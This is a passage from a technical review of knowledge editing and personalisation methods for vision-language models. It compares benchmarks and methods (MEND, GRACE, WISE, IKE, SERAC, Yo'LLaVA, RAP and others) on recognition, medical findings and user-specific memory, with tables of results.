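where m₁ and m₀ are the average recognition scores for concepts the model can and can't describe, s is the standard deviation of all the recognition scores, and p is the share of concepts it can describe. The square root is 0.50 for the smallest Qwen3-VL, which can describe 56.2% of the concepts, but only 0.29 for GPT-5.2, which can describe 90.5%. An equally large difference in recognition therefore gives GPT-5.2 a correlation about 40% lower. The actual differences are similar, at 26.5 points for the small model and 22.2 for GPT-5.2.

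### Correcting a recognition error

Each edit in the editing tests consists of a picture the model has failed to recognise, a question such as "What is this instrument called?", and the correct name. The smallest Qwen3-VL made 871 of these recognition errors on the test concepts. The table shows its scores, in percent, after single edits.

| Method | Reliability | Image generality | Text locality | Image locality |
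|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, connector | 98.5 | 25.1 | 93.0 | 77.7 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 100.0 | 63.4 | 75.7 | 84.2 |
| MEND | 92.3 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 82.3 |
| GRACE | 99.5 | 4.6 | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| WISE, text-based routing | 100.0 | 98.1 | 93.0 | 38.4 |
| WISE, image-based routing | 83.8 | 79.6 | 92.9 | 72.9 |
| IKE | 99.7 | 99.8 | 23.4 | 31.7 |

Every method can correct the error on the original picture, but they differ greatly in image generality, which is success on a second picture of the same concept. Fine-tuning the connector does badly on this test, and the number of weights it changes doesn't seem to matter much. Gemma 3's connector has only 4.4 million weights, compared with 27 million in the small Qwen3-VL's, yet its image generality was still 22.5%.

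GRACE's regions are again too small, so its edits fail on nearly every new picture. IKE's edits apply too broadly, because the model can copy the name from the prompt whatever the picture shows. It keeps less than a third of its answers about unrelated pictures.

MEND gives the best balance on this model, but on Gemma 3 its image generality fell to 62.7%, about the same as fine-tuning the language model (62.4%).

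The second pictures in CulturalBind are a harder test than those in entity benchmarks because they are less similar to the pictures used for the edits. The average similarity between the two pictures, measured with the image encoder SigLIP 2, is 0.756 in CulturalBind, compared with 0.853 in VLKEB and 0.845 for the entities in MMKE-Bench.

As in MMKE-Bench, high image generality still doesn't prove recognition, because an edited model that called every instrument a nadaswaram would get full marks. CulturalBind's locality test is harder than one using randomly selected pictures, because its pictures resemble the edit, but it pairs them with different questions from a general dataset and never shows the model an oboe and asks "What is this instrument called?"

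The material for such a test already exists in CROPE, one of CulturalBind's two sources. CROPE pairs each concept with another that looks similar or has a similar function, and the researchers collected pictures of both. Without this test, it is hard to tell how much of MEND's 85.9% comes from recognition.

### Does the rest of the knowledge follow?

CulturalBind tests portability in two ways. In one, the model gets the concept's name without a picture and answers a question about its appearance. In the other, it gets the picture used for the edit and answers a background question. Scores ranged from about 7% to 28% across all methods and models.

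The edits don't seem to have helped on questions without a picture. Connector fine-tuning can't affect the answers to these questions, so its score of 15.7% on the small Qwen3-VL should be the unedited model's score. The best method, IKE, reached 15.8%, while MEND fell to 12.7% and WISE with text-based routing to 7.2%. On the two larger models, no method beat connector fine-tuning.

This is a demanding test for an edit that supplies only a name and one photograph. Background questions are a more reasonable test, because once the model has the name, it could use what it already knows. Yet in a sample of these answers from the small Qwen3-VL, 23 went from wrong to right, 29 from right to wrong, and 396 stayed the same. The edited model could name the instrument but was no better at saying where people play it. The possible gain was limited, though, because the unedited model answers only about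 a third of the background questions correctly even when it has the name.

These are all single edits. When the researchers made edits one after another, performance had already dropped sharply by the fiftieth.

### Medical findings

A medical finding, such as fluid around the lungs, is also a visual concept. It looks different in different patients, and may also look different on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Several benchmarks cover medical edits, but some, such as *MultiMedEdit* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), test generality only with reworded questions.

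Xu, Wang and colleagues built *MedMKEB*, which contains 6,987 edits and 13,060 images. Each edit has a deliberately false answer, the option most similar to the correct one. For example, an X-ray of a pulmonary nodule gets the answer "pleural effusion". Another image of the same finding tests image generality, which is whether the edit carries over to other images.

After connector fine-tuning, LLaVA gave the false answer for 97.02% of new images, almost as often as for the original images (99.07%). The same method got only 25.1% on new pictures in CulturalBind. But LLaVA kept just 12.17% of its answers about unrelated medical images, compared with 77.7% for Qwen3-VL in CulturalBind. An edit that disrupts so many other answers may well produce the false answer for almost any image, whether or not it shows the finding.

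In MedMKEB, MEND reached 99.69% image generality and 91.77% image locality on LLaVA, while every other method was below 45% locality on all six models. But the unrelated images used to measure locality come with their own questions, so MEND's result doesn't show that the edit depends on the finding in the image.

M3Bench, from *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026), includes the missing comparison, which keeps the question the same but shows images of other conditions or body parts. The benchmark has 16,276 questions about 1,398 images, and its edits correct real errors. It measures generality by how many previously wrong answers the edit fixes, and locality by how many previously right answers stay right.

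The next table gives the range of single-edit scores across four medical models, on a scale from 0 to 1. LoRA trains small additional matrices throughout the language model.

| Test | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.18–0.27 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Same question, new image of the finding | 0.29–0.46 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.73–0.82 | 0.88–1.00 |
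| Same question, unrelated image | 0.39–0.50 | 0.47–0.75 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.40–0.65 |
| Same disease, different type of scan | 0.05–0.12 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.05–0.22 | 0.15–0.41 |
| Finding appears alongside others | 0.12–0.17 | 0.09–0.24 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.28–0.63 |

LoRA's edits carry over to nearly every new image of the finding, but they break between 35% and 60% of the correct answers to the same question about unrelated images. On two general-purpose models, Janus-Pro and Qwen3.5, they break 83% and 75%. Much of LoRA's success on new images must therefore come from tying the new answer to the question rather than to the image. The many yes-or-no questions in this test make the problem worse, because a model that learns to say "yes" will be right about every image that shows the finding.

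MEND's low scores in M3Bench are surprising after its success in MedMKEB. On LLaVA-Med, which both studies tested, its reliability was 97.59% in MedMKEB and 26% in M3Bench. One likely reason is that Zhu and colleagues let the model write its own answer, while many editing evaluations supply the correct preceding words and check only the next one. Differences in the data and in MEND's training may also contribute.

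All four methods do badly when the type of scan changes. An X-ray contains little information about what the same disease looks like on an MRI scan, so an edit made with one image can succeed only if the model already connects the two. Because the questions can also change in this test, the low scores aren't due to the images alone. But LoRA scored at least 0.67 on reworded questions about the original image, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a drop to between 0.15 and 0.41.

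More examples may help. After 200 edits in a row, LoRA's score on other types of scan rose on all four medical models, to between 0.39 and 0.58. But on different questions about the same disease, only 3% to 11% of previously correct answers were still correct after the edits.

The hardest comparison in M3Bench uses two images of the same patient. Zhu and colleagues edit the model with the earlier image and test it on the later one, by which time the finding may have disappeared, persisted or newly appeared. In one case, the model missed a consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, and BalancEdit corrected the error. Three months later, the patient's lungs were healthy. The unedited model answered correctly for the later image, but the edited model still reported a consolidation. A score of 1 on this test would mean that the edits caused no errors on the later images.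 Across the four medical models, BalancEdit scored between 0.48 and 0.60, and LoRA between 0.42 and 0.52.

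## How are models taught about one user's possessions, people and habits?

Suppose a user has a chipped blue mug that she calls Otto and drinks green tea from every morning. Teaching a model about Otto adds knowledge without correcting any, because "a blue mug" was already a true description and should remain available after the edit. *Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested an unedited LLaVA on 40 subjects, which included people, pets, objects, landmarks and fictional characters. When asked whether one of these subjects was in a photo, LLaVA always answered "no". Its balanced accuracy was therefore 50%, since it was right only about the photos without the subject.

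If the user now photographs her kitchen counter and asks what to make in the mug, the model has to recognise Otto, recall the green tea, and use both in its answer. *MMKE-Bench*'s user-specific edits are a weak test of recognition, because a model may already recognise most of their subjects. Work on "personalisation" concentrates on recognition. (Researchers in this area call Otto a "concept", although it is a single object, not a category.) *Contextualized Visual Personalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares five earlier systems and lists the evaluation for four of them as name recall, meaning whether the model uses the subject's name. That is slightly unfair to Yo'LLaVA, which was also tested on multiple-choice questions, though these were mostly about what a subject looks like or where it is in the picture.

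### A recogniser outside the model

MyVLM (Alaluf and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these systems. As Hao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *RAP*, it has two parts for each subject. A small classifier outside the model detects whether the subject is in the picture, and a learned embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the subject, leads the model to mention it by name. Training the classifier requires several photos of the subject and about 150 pictures without it, and training the embedding requires captions.

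On MyVLM's own collection of 29 objects, the classifiers accepted 96.6% of the photos that showed the right object and rejected 90.9% of those that didn't. A mistake at this stage carries through to the model's output. *Personalization Toolkit* (2025) shows a case in which the user has registered a cat statue and a doll, and MyVLM captions a photo of the doll as the cat statue. MyVLM also can't answer questions without a picture, so it couldn't tell the user from memory what colour the mug Otto is.

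### Learning new words from five photos

Yo'LLaVA does without the outside classifier. It adds the name to the model's vocabulary as a new token, together with 16 further tokens that have no meaning at first, and starts every prompt with a sentence of the form "Otto is t₁ t₂ … t₁₆". Training adjusts only the input vectors of these 17 tokens and the one column of output weights that the model needs to write the name. If θ stands for these numbers, I for the image, q for the question and x₁ to x_L for the tokens of the right answer, the training minimises

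$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\left(x_j\mid I,q,x_{<j}\right)$$

This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with nearly all the weights frozen. The version of LLaVA in these experiments has 13 billion weights and represents each token with 5,120 numbers, so everything it learns about Otto has to fit into about 92,000 numbers.

The choice of training examples strongly affects accuracy. A model trained only on the five photos of Otto could learn to answer "yes" to every question about it, so Nguyen and colleagues add about 100 random pictures with the answer "no". The model might still mistake every blue mug for Otto, so they also add about 100 look-alikes, chosen from a large web collection as the pictures closest to the user's photos in CLIP's representation. Training on recognition alone gave 70.7% balanced accuracy. Adding questions about appearance raised this to 75.4%,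 and adding the look-alikes raised it to 91.4%.

LLaVA first answers questions about appearance, such as "What color is this subject?", from a photo. Training then omits the photo, because otherwise the model could read the colour off the picture and the new tokens would learn nothing.

In the main test, Yo'LLaVA recognised the subject in 94.9% of the photos that showed it and correctly said "no" to 89.8% of the others, an average of 92.4%. At these rates, it would produce many false matches on a phone, where most photos don't show the subject. If the subject were in 20 photos out of 1,000, the model would find about 19 of them but also report it in about 100 others, so roughly five out of six "yes" answers would be wrong. The test was also fairly easy, because the photos without the subject showed the other 39 subjects, so the model mostly had to tell a mug, for example, from dogs, people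 and buildings.

None of this training covers the green tea. Nguyen and colleagues suggest linking a subject's tokens to records of things like a pet's preferences, but leave this to future work.

### Several subjects at once

Tokens that work on their own can interfere with each other when a user has more than one subject. An, Yang and colleagues (*MC-LLaVA*, 2025) trained Yo'LLaVA's tokens for each subject separately and then loaded several sets together. Accuracy on questions about one subject fell from 84.1% to 74.4%.

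MC-LLaVA trains all the subjects together, so that photos of each one serve as negative examples for the others. With m subjects and n photos of each, this gives at least m(m − 1)n extra examples, or 120 for four subjects with ten photos each. To give the new tokens a better starting point, MC-LLaVA encodes the photos, removes the background, groups the remaining features into 16 clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a token's initial value.

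MC-LLaVA compares each region of a new picture with stored features of every subject. It subtracts the average similarity over all subjects, so a region that resembles all of them doesn't count as a match. If enough of the picture matches a subject, MC-LLaVA puts a numbered mark on the best-matching spot and adds a line to the prompt linking the number to the subject's name.

MC-LLaVA scored 91.2% on questions about one subject and 84.5% on questions about several, using An and colleagues' own pictures, mostly of film characters. Starting from a version of Yo'LLaVA without look-alikes, joint training raised the overall score from 69.5% to 77.9%. Adding the better starting tokens raised it to 83.2%, and adding the marks raised it to 87.8%. However, each test scene had only two to four subjects, about the size of a small household. Adding a fifth would presumably require retraining, because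 the negative examples for each subject are pictures of the others in the group.

### One photo and no new training

Pham, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Large Vision-Language Models*, report that Yo'LLaVA takes about 40 minutes to train for each person. Their system, PLVM, produces the same components in one pass from one photo. An image encoder, DINOv2, turns the photo into 257 vectors, one for the whole picture and 256 for its parts. Two small networks convert the first vector into the name's input vector and output weights, and a third compresses the other 256 into 16 tokens. Pham and colleagues train these networks once, on 70,000 generated pictures of celebrities. The loss gives extra weight to the words "yes" and "no", because a model that gets this word right can write the rest of the sentence without using the picture.

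PLVM scored 85.8% on recognising 46 people, against 74.9% for Yo'LLaVA. Yo'LLaVA's score may have dropped from 92.4% partly because every wrong picture in this test shows another person. GPT-4V scored 88.5% with just the reference photo in its prompt, though the photo took up about 1,000 tokens instead of 16. PLVM was trained and tested only on people, so these results don't show whether it can recognise possessions such as mugs.

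RAP, Hao and colleagues' own system, keeps a database. Each record holds a photo, a name and a short description, and the photo's CLIP features serve as the key. When a new picture arrives, RAP works in three steps:

1. An object detector finds things that belong to the categories in the database, such as mugs or dogs.
2. RAP encodes each of these regions with CLIP and retrieves the records whose keys are closest. If the question mentions a name, it can also look up the record directly.
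3. The model receives the picture, the question, and the photos and descriptions from the two best records.

The model needs some training to read such records, but only once for all users. Without this training, LLaVA usually reported that the subject was present whenever it was given a record. It answered "yes" for every photo that showed the subject, but rejected only 2.5% of those that didn't. Hao and colleagues trained LLaVA on 260,000 examples, some of which included irrelevant records to ignore. After this training, RAP recognised the subject in 97.9% of the photos that showed it and rejected 98.2% of the others. On the phone with 1,000 photos, that would leave about 18 false reports instead of 100.

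When An and colleagues tested RAP on the same subjects, it scored 84.5% instead of 98.0%. They suspect that RAP has trouble detecting when a subject is absent. Different databases or detector settings may also explain the gap, so 98% is probably near the highest score to expect.

The five systems store quite different things, and some don't fit neatly into the division between parameter updates and memories.

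| System | Stored for each subject | Training for each subject | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyVLM | A classifier and an embedding | Yes | Memory, with the classifier deciding when to use it |
| Yo'LLaVA | 17 token vectors and an output column | Yes | Parameter update that adds weights |
| MC-LLaVA | The same, plus image features | Yes, all subjects together | Parameter update with a small memory |
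| PLVM | 16 tokens, an input vector and output weights | No | Memory that an encoder writes |
| RAP | A photo, a name and a description | No | Memory |

*Keep the General, Inject the Specific* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) relies more purely on updating parameters, fine-tuning the model itself on a three-part dialogue about each photo. The first part is an ordinary caption. The second is a question about whether the photo has to do with something unrelated, and the answer is no. Only the third part contains the new knowledge, such as the name of a user's cat, and it gets half the weight in the loss. The other two are meant to protect what the model already knew.

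### Otto in a new photo

The user now takes a picture at work. Otto is half hidden behind a laptop, with its chip facing away, and a colleague's mug of the same make stands in front. She asks, "What do I usually drink from this?"

A learned-token system may fail before it processes the image if she asks about "this" instead of using Otto's name. According to *Personalization Toolkit*, both MyVLM and Yo'LLaVA work only when the question contains the subject's name. Loading the tokens for everything she owns would avoid that problem but bring back the interference that An and colleagues found. If she does ask about Otto by name, the tokens have to distinguish two nearly identical mugs. Their training included blue mugs from the web but not the colleague's, and the chip that would tell the two apart is out of sight.

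The tokens describe only what Otto looks like, so even perfect recognition would not give the answer. If the developer added a sentence about green tea to the prompt, the model would probably answer "green tea" for whichever mug it took to be Otto.

RAP stores the green tea in Otto's record, and the question doesn't have to name Otto. But the detector may miss the half-hidden mug and find only the colleague's. RAP then retrieves the nearest records, however dissimilar they are, because it has no similarity threshold like the one in VICE. It is likely to retrieve Otto's record for the wrong mug, and the model has to compare two photos to detect the mismatch. With a larger database, RAP may also fail to retrieve Otto's record when Otto is in the picture. With 500 subjects, the right record was still among the first five more than 90% of the time, but RAP's version of LLaVA receives only two.

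Even when the model is given the right record about a user, it may still answer "coffee", because that is what people usually drink from mugs at work. *Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (2026) addresses this problem by running the model with the user's profile, with a deliberately different profile and with an empty one. It uses the differences between these runs to strengthen the part of the answer that comes from the real profile. The method therefore needs several runs for each question.

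### Recognising someone and knowing what they like

*MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition and the use of preferences separately. Its benchmark has 111 subjects (people, animals, objects and characters) and 10,017 image-question pairs. The models receive a one-sentence description or two photos of the subject in the prompt, with no training, and answer either immediately or after ten turns of unrelated conversation.

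For people, the prompt also lists likes and dislikes. A typical question is which activity in a pictured scene the person would enjoy most. One wrong option is an activity the person likes that isn't in the picture, and others are in the picture but don't suit the person. The model therefore has to use both the picture and the preferences to answer correctly.

Kim and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. All are much less capable than the models of late 2026. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

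| Models | Turns in between | Preferences | Recognising people | Animals | Objects | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 52.8 | 74.3 | 69.2 | 75.7 | 67.3 |
| Closed | 0 | 37.0 | 68.9 | 73.4 | 79.1 | 65.3 |
| Open | 10 | 46.0 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Closed | 10 | 34.7 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 56.9 |

Humans scored 92.1% on the whole benchmark. The models did much worse on preferences than on recognition, and models that did well on general tests of visual reasoning had no clear advantage. The closed models' low scores partly reflect company policy, because all except Gemini often declined to identify or discuss a person. One model gave evasive answers to 2,237 of the 7,501 questions about people. On questions about objects, where this problem doesn't arise, the closed models did slightly better than the open ones at first.

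In a separate test with six open models, recognition accuracy was 79.3% with a paragraph of text and 73.3% with five photos. But when the wrong picture showed another animal of the same species, accuracy with a description dropped sharply, while accuracy with photos held up well. Describing Otto as a chipped blue mug would probably be enough to find it among plates and bottles, but a photo would help more in telling it apart from the colleague's mug.

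### Memories that build themselves

All the systems described so far need the user to introduce Otto. Newer ones try to learn about the mug when it repeatedly appears in photos she sends for other reasons. The strongest 2026 study of this is *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence*, by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues.

One dataset contains about 172 generated, illustrated conversations for each of ten invented users. Its 696 multiple-choice questions ask about people and possessions that recur in the pictures, and about facts that nobody states. For instance, a cat tree in the background implies that the user has a cat. Some pictures are meant to mislead, such as one of a friend's living room that looks like the user's.

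VisualMem uses each picture and the conversation around it to work out whose things the picture shows. If this is unclear, it sets the picture aside and checks again when it has more evidence. Once it has worked out whose things a picture shows, it extracts relationships, recurring people and objects with reference images, and lasting facts. It stores the facts as text in MemOS, an existing memory system. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model for all results.

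| Method | Tokens given to the model | People | Possessions and pets | Facts from images alone | Facts from images and text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 325,000 | 100.0 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| VisualMem | 1,980 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 77.9 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| MemOS alone | 1,187 | 45.0 | 59.9 | 52.1 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

The first row shows that a strong 2026 model can handle nearly all of this without any edit if it sees everything. The difficulty is deciding what to keep. MemOS stores captions, and a caption such as "a desk with a laptop and a mug" permanently loses the information needed to identify Otto. Without the waiting list, the score for people fell from 95.0% to 60.0%, while the score for possessions fell only from 91.1% to 90.2%. Possessions may be easier here than in real life, because the image generator drew each one from the same reference picture every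 time.

Real personal archives are harder for models. *To Memories and Beyond* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReaLMem, a benchmark that uses 2,508 photos and videos supplied by seven people from their own collections. The best model given the whole history correctly answered 82.6% of the questions about past events, while memory systems answered between 46.8% and 69.4%. The three models given the whole history also ranked what the person would choose in a new situation, and scored 57.9 to 59.2 on a scale based on rank correlation. If that scale maps correlations from −1 to 1 onto 0 to 100, random guessing would score 50.

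Captions did as well as pictures on ReaLMem (82.6% and 81.0% respectively on past events), which seems to contradict the VisualMem results. This is probably because both came with dialogues based on the owners' written explanations of their photos. Without the dialogues, the score fell to 57.4%. Captions are therefore good enough when someone has already written down the personal details, such as that the mug is called Otto.

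### When the habit changes

If the user gives up green tea for coffee, a database is the easiest thing to correct. Hao and colleagues changed a dog's favourite food from "chicken" to "beef" in its database record, and RAP then answered "beef" without retraining. If Otto's appearance changed, for example because its handle broke, Yo'LLaVA would probably need new photos and another round of training.

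People rarely edit records, though. They just start mentioning coffee, and the system has to work out what this means. ChronoProfiler, which Zhou and colleagues introduce along with ReaLMem, compares each new statement with the user's profile and treats it as new, a duplicate, an update or a conflict. It also gives each item a stability score, which it builds from three numbers:

$$s_{\text{support}}=1-e^{-n/\tau_s},\qquad s_{\text{duration}}=1-e^{-(t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}})/\tau_d},\qquad s_{\text{recency}}=e^{-(T-t_{\text{last}})/\tau_r}$$

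Here n is the number of times the item has come up, t_first and t_last are when it first and last came up, T is the current time, and the τs are fixed constants. ChronoProfiler weights each of the three numbers by how much it varies across the user's profile, adds them up and rescales the result.

Suppose a user mentioned green tea 20 times over three years, most recently six months ago, and has mentioned coffee twice in the past month, most recently today. With constants of five mentions, one year and one year, and equal weights, green tea scores about 0.85 before rescaling and coffee about 0.47. Green tea scores higher even though the user has dropped the habit, so a correct answer depends on the system detecting the update. In tests with three models, adding the score raised results on questions about habits and preferences by 0.3 to 2.7 points and changed those on predicting choices by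 between −1.2 and +0.6 points.

*According to Me* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 1,038 questions about roughly four years of real photos, videos and emails. Some questions require the model to let a later record override an earlier one, as when a final hotel invoice replaces the original booking. Even leading models repeatedly got such questions wrong when they were given exactly the right records. On the hardest set of questions, which need about six records each, every system scored below 20%.

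Researchers have studied deletion less. Deleting Otto's record from RAP removes both the photo and the detail about green tea, because the model's weights store neither. Yo'LLaVA is almost as simple, since discarding the new tokens and the output column restores the original model. Fine-tuning like Hong and colleagues' leaves no separate part to remove, though a user who kept a copy of the old weights could go back to it.

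Deleting a fact is more awkward in VisualMem, which may have a reference image of Otto in one store, a sentence about green tea in another, and old photos still on the waiting list. If a deletion misses the photos, the system could infer the same fact again when it next processes them. Nguyen and colleagues call for users to control what such systems store, but their benchmark doesn't test whether a deleted fact stays deleted.

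## Do memory-based and in-context editors do better than parameter updates?

On single edits, neither family is clearly ahead. With visual concepts, IKE's edits applied too broadly and GRACE's too narrowly, while MEND, a parameter update, had a better balance than either on the smallest Qwen3-VL model. Memory-based editors should have an advantage in long series of edits, because adding an edit to a store doesn't alter the ones already there.

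### Gestures and users in a growing series

Du and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5 to compare two forms of fine-tuning with SERAC, which stores edits and passes matching queries to a second model. They made one edit, then others, and then asked about the first. For user-specific knowledge, they counted users instead of edits, with up to nine items per user. The table shows the percentage of correct tokens after a single edit and after ten edits or five users. The last column shows how many answers about unrelated pictures stayed the same.

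| Knowledge | Method | Original picture | New picture | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Fine-tuning, language model | 48.2 → 43.8 | 48.5 → 44.5 | 18.2 → 8.1 |
| Entity | Fine-tuning, connector | 38.5 → 31.4 | 39.4 → 31.4 | 9.4 → 1.3 |
| Entity | SERAC | 34.4 → 34.4 | 33.9 → 33.9 | 99.2 → 98.4 |
| Semantic | Fine-tuning, language model | 49.4 → 45.1 | 49.0 → 42.1 | 16.1 → 7.0 |
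| Semantic | Fine-tuning, connector | 44.5 → 29.8 | 35.4 → 23.9 | 19.4 → 1.4 |
| Semantic | SERAC | 41.1 → 29.9 | 41.8 → 31.1 | 34.5 → 13.5 |
| User-specific | Fine-tuning, language model | 48.3 → 41.6 | 49.1 → 41.7 | 20.1 → 19.4 |
| User-specific | Fine-tuning, connector | 42.4 → 29.2 | 44.9 → 28.0 | 10.8 → 16.6 |
| User-specific | SERAC | 37.3 → 38.0 | 37.8 → 38.1 | 99.7 → 100.0 |

Fine-tuned models forget, especially when the edits are in the connector. SERAC's scores for entities and users hardly change, which Du and colleagues attribute to its explicit memory, but its image reliability on semantic edits falls from 41.09% to 29.93%. Going by these numbers, a memory preserves facts about named entities and users but not the meaning of gestures, though there are reasons to doubt both conclusions.

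### Did SERAC apply its edits?

On LLaVA-1.5, SERAC's text reliability was almost the same as connector fine-tuning's, which equals the unedited model's score. The single-edit results for all three models show the extent of this.

| Model | Entity, connector | Entity, SERAC | Semantic, connector | Semantic, SERAC | User, connector | User, SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 20.89 | 20.90 | 18.17 | 18.26 | 7.46 | 7.46 |
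| MiniGPT-4 | 31.89 | 31.88 | 24.93 | 27.08 | 21.07 | 21.09 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.72 | 35.70 | 28.92 | 29.01 | 42.40 | 42.24 |

Eight of the nine pairs differ by less than 0.2 points. It is unlikely that SERAC's second model answered the questions and matched the unedited model by chance eight times. The exception is semantic knowledge on MiniGPT-4, where SERAC scored about two points higher. Its text locality was also lowest there, at 98.70%, as one would expect if it had applied a few edits and occasionally applied them to the wrong question.

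The same thing happens in the longer series, where the two methods have identical text reliability for all three kinds of knowledge after ten edits or five users on BLIP-2. The published tables suggest that SERAC almost never used its edits on questions without pictures, but Du and colleagues don't report how often its classifier accepted a query. If SERAC did almost never use its edits, it had nothing to forget, and its steady scores for entities and users are very weak evidence about memory.

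The fall on semantic edits is doubtful for a different reason. It starts from 41.09% reliability and 34.53% image locality, but Du and colleagues' own table of single edits lists 29.97% and 99.98% for the same editor and model. If 29.97% is the right starting point, reliability didn't fall. SERAC's semantic score on BLIP-2 also appears to drop, from 30.39% to 17.19%, but its single-edit score on that model was 18.61%. The starting row looks much more like LLaVA's single-edit results than BLIP-2's, so it may be in the wrong table.

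By the third edit in the semantic series on LLaVA, SERAC was changing about 86% of answers about unrelated pictures, so it was clearly active. Perhaps its classifier, which reads only text, accepted nearly every question about a picture, and the second model then used whichever stored edit had the most similar wording. It could pick the wrong edit only once the store held more than one, which would explain a sudden fall in the score. But the score should then have kept falling as the store grew, and it only went from 29.7% at 3 edits to 28.2% at 80.

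If the unedited model scores about 30% on these questions, fine-tuning the language model looks better than the comparison with SERAC suggests. Its score was about 19 points above that level at first, 15 points above after ten edits, and 8 points above after 80. Fine-tuning the connector had lost its entire gain by the tenth edit. But fine-tuning the language model also changed many unrelated answers. After 80 edits, the model gave the same answers as before to only 43% of unrelated text questions and 6% of unrelated picture questions.

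SERAC can work when it applies its edits. In *MINED*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) edited facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club, and that LLaVA-1.5 had got wrong. They made all the edits in a row and then tested every one. The average score over nine tasks fell from 97.2% with single edits to 54.0% for fine-tuning the language model, from 86.6% to 34.8% for fine-tuning the vision side, and from 61.6% to 51.2% for SERAC.

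These averages hide most of SERAC's advantage. Two of the tasks ask about an impossible date, and the right response is to refuse. The fine-tuned language model still scored at least 99% on them, perhaps because a general habit of refusing is enough to get every such question right. On the three tasks that ask directly for the fact, the fine-tuned model's average fell from about 95% to 30%, while SERAC's fell from 69% to 59%. The unedited model scored between 7% and 17% on those three tasks across the whole benchmark, so SERAC must have been using its edits. However, these are all entity facts, and a question about a club or a company is easier to match to an edit by its wording than a question about a signal.

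### Why IKE is missing from these tests

IKE had the highest image reliability for all three kinds of knowledge on LLaVA-1.5, but no study of long series of edits includes it. Du and colleagues write that the edited samples would also have to serve as test samples. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* leaves IKE out because it has no mechanism for accumulating edits, and Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, call such a test meaningless for it. The underlying problem is that IKE stores nothing. The tester puts the right fact into the prompt before each question, so the hundredth edit in a series would get the same prompt, and the same score, as it would as a single edit.

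IKE's single-edit scores therefore assume a perfect retriever. In practice, something has to find the right fact among all the stored ones. If it succeeds for a share h of the questions, and the model otherwise answers as if unedited, the expected score is

$$s=h\,s_{\text{found}}+(1-h)\,s_{\text{missed}}$$

For semantic edits on LLaVA-1.5, IKE scored 61.9% with the right description in the prompt, and the unedited model probably scores about 30%. If so, the retriever would have to find the right description 57% of the time for IKE to match the 48.3% that fine-tuning reached on single edits, but only 26% of the time to match fine-tuning after 80 edits. IKE could therefore beat fine-tuning on gestures even with a rather poor retriever, provided that a miss leaves the prompt empty. Retrieving the wrong description, such as the rule for a corner when the question is about offside, could lower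 the score below that of an empty prompt.

IKE scores worse on locality because the tester puts the edit in the prompt even for unrelated questions, where a good retriever would leave it out. VICE uses IKE's demonstrations but also decides whether a question needs the edit. After 1,000 edits to LLaVA-1.5, it kept 98% of the model's answers about unrelated pictures.

### Learning 250 concepts one at a time

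*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* taught Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 the names of concepts such as the nadaswaram, one after another, in five random orders. After each stage, up to 250 edits, the researchers tested every concept taught so far. They included DPO, a form of preference training that raises the probability of the right name and lowers that of the model's own earlier mistake. They left out IKE. They also left out MEND, because its auxiliary network learns from the original weights and its updates become unreliable once those weights have changed.

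Every method got much worse within 50 edits, and none had a consistent lead between 50 and 200. At 250 edits, language-model fine-tuning and DPO fell to almost zero on both sizes of Qwen3-VL. The average scores of GRACE and one version of WISE held up better, but only because the average includes locality. Their reliability and generality also declined, and GRACE's generality had been close to zero from the start.

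The researchers then compared the earliest and latest quarters of the edits on the smallest Qwen3-VL, to separate edits the model forgot from edits it never learned. The table gives the accuracy for each quarter, in percent.

| Method | Original picture, earliest → latest | New picture, earliest → latest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, connector | 8.8 → 53.6 | 2.7 → 5.6 |
| Fine-tuning, language model | 19.2 → 54.4 | 10.4 → 35.2 |
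| DPO | 16.8 → 56.8 | 15.3 → 34.7 |
| WISE, text-based routing | 29.6 → 24.8 | 20.8 → 25.6 |
| WISE, image-based routing | 29.6 → 31.2 | 26.4 → 28.0 |

(A collapsed model couldn't score 54.4% on its latest edits, so these figures presumably come from an earlier stage or from a run that didn't collapse.)

With parameter updates, the model forgets early edits. WISE does better than parameter updates on old edits but much worse on recent ones. It scores about the same on both, so forgetting isn't its problem. The researchers suspect that the accumulated edits interfere with one another. This is plausible because WISE stores all its edits in one copied matrix, and in these tests each edit changed a random 20% of the matrix's entries. After 250 edits, an average entry has been changed 50 times.

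The settings may exaggerate the decline. The researchers chose the learning rates and layers that gave the best single-edit results and kept them for the series of edits, with up to 30 update steps per edit. Gentler settings might have taught each concept less firmly but delayed the decline.

### Thousands of facts

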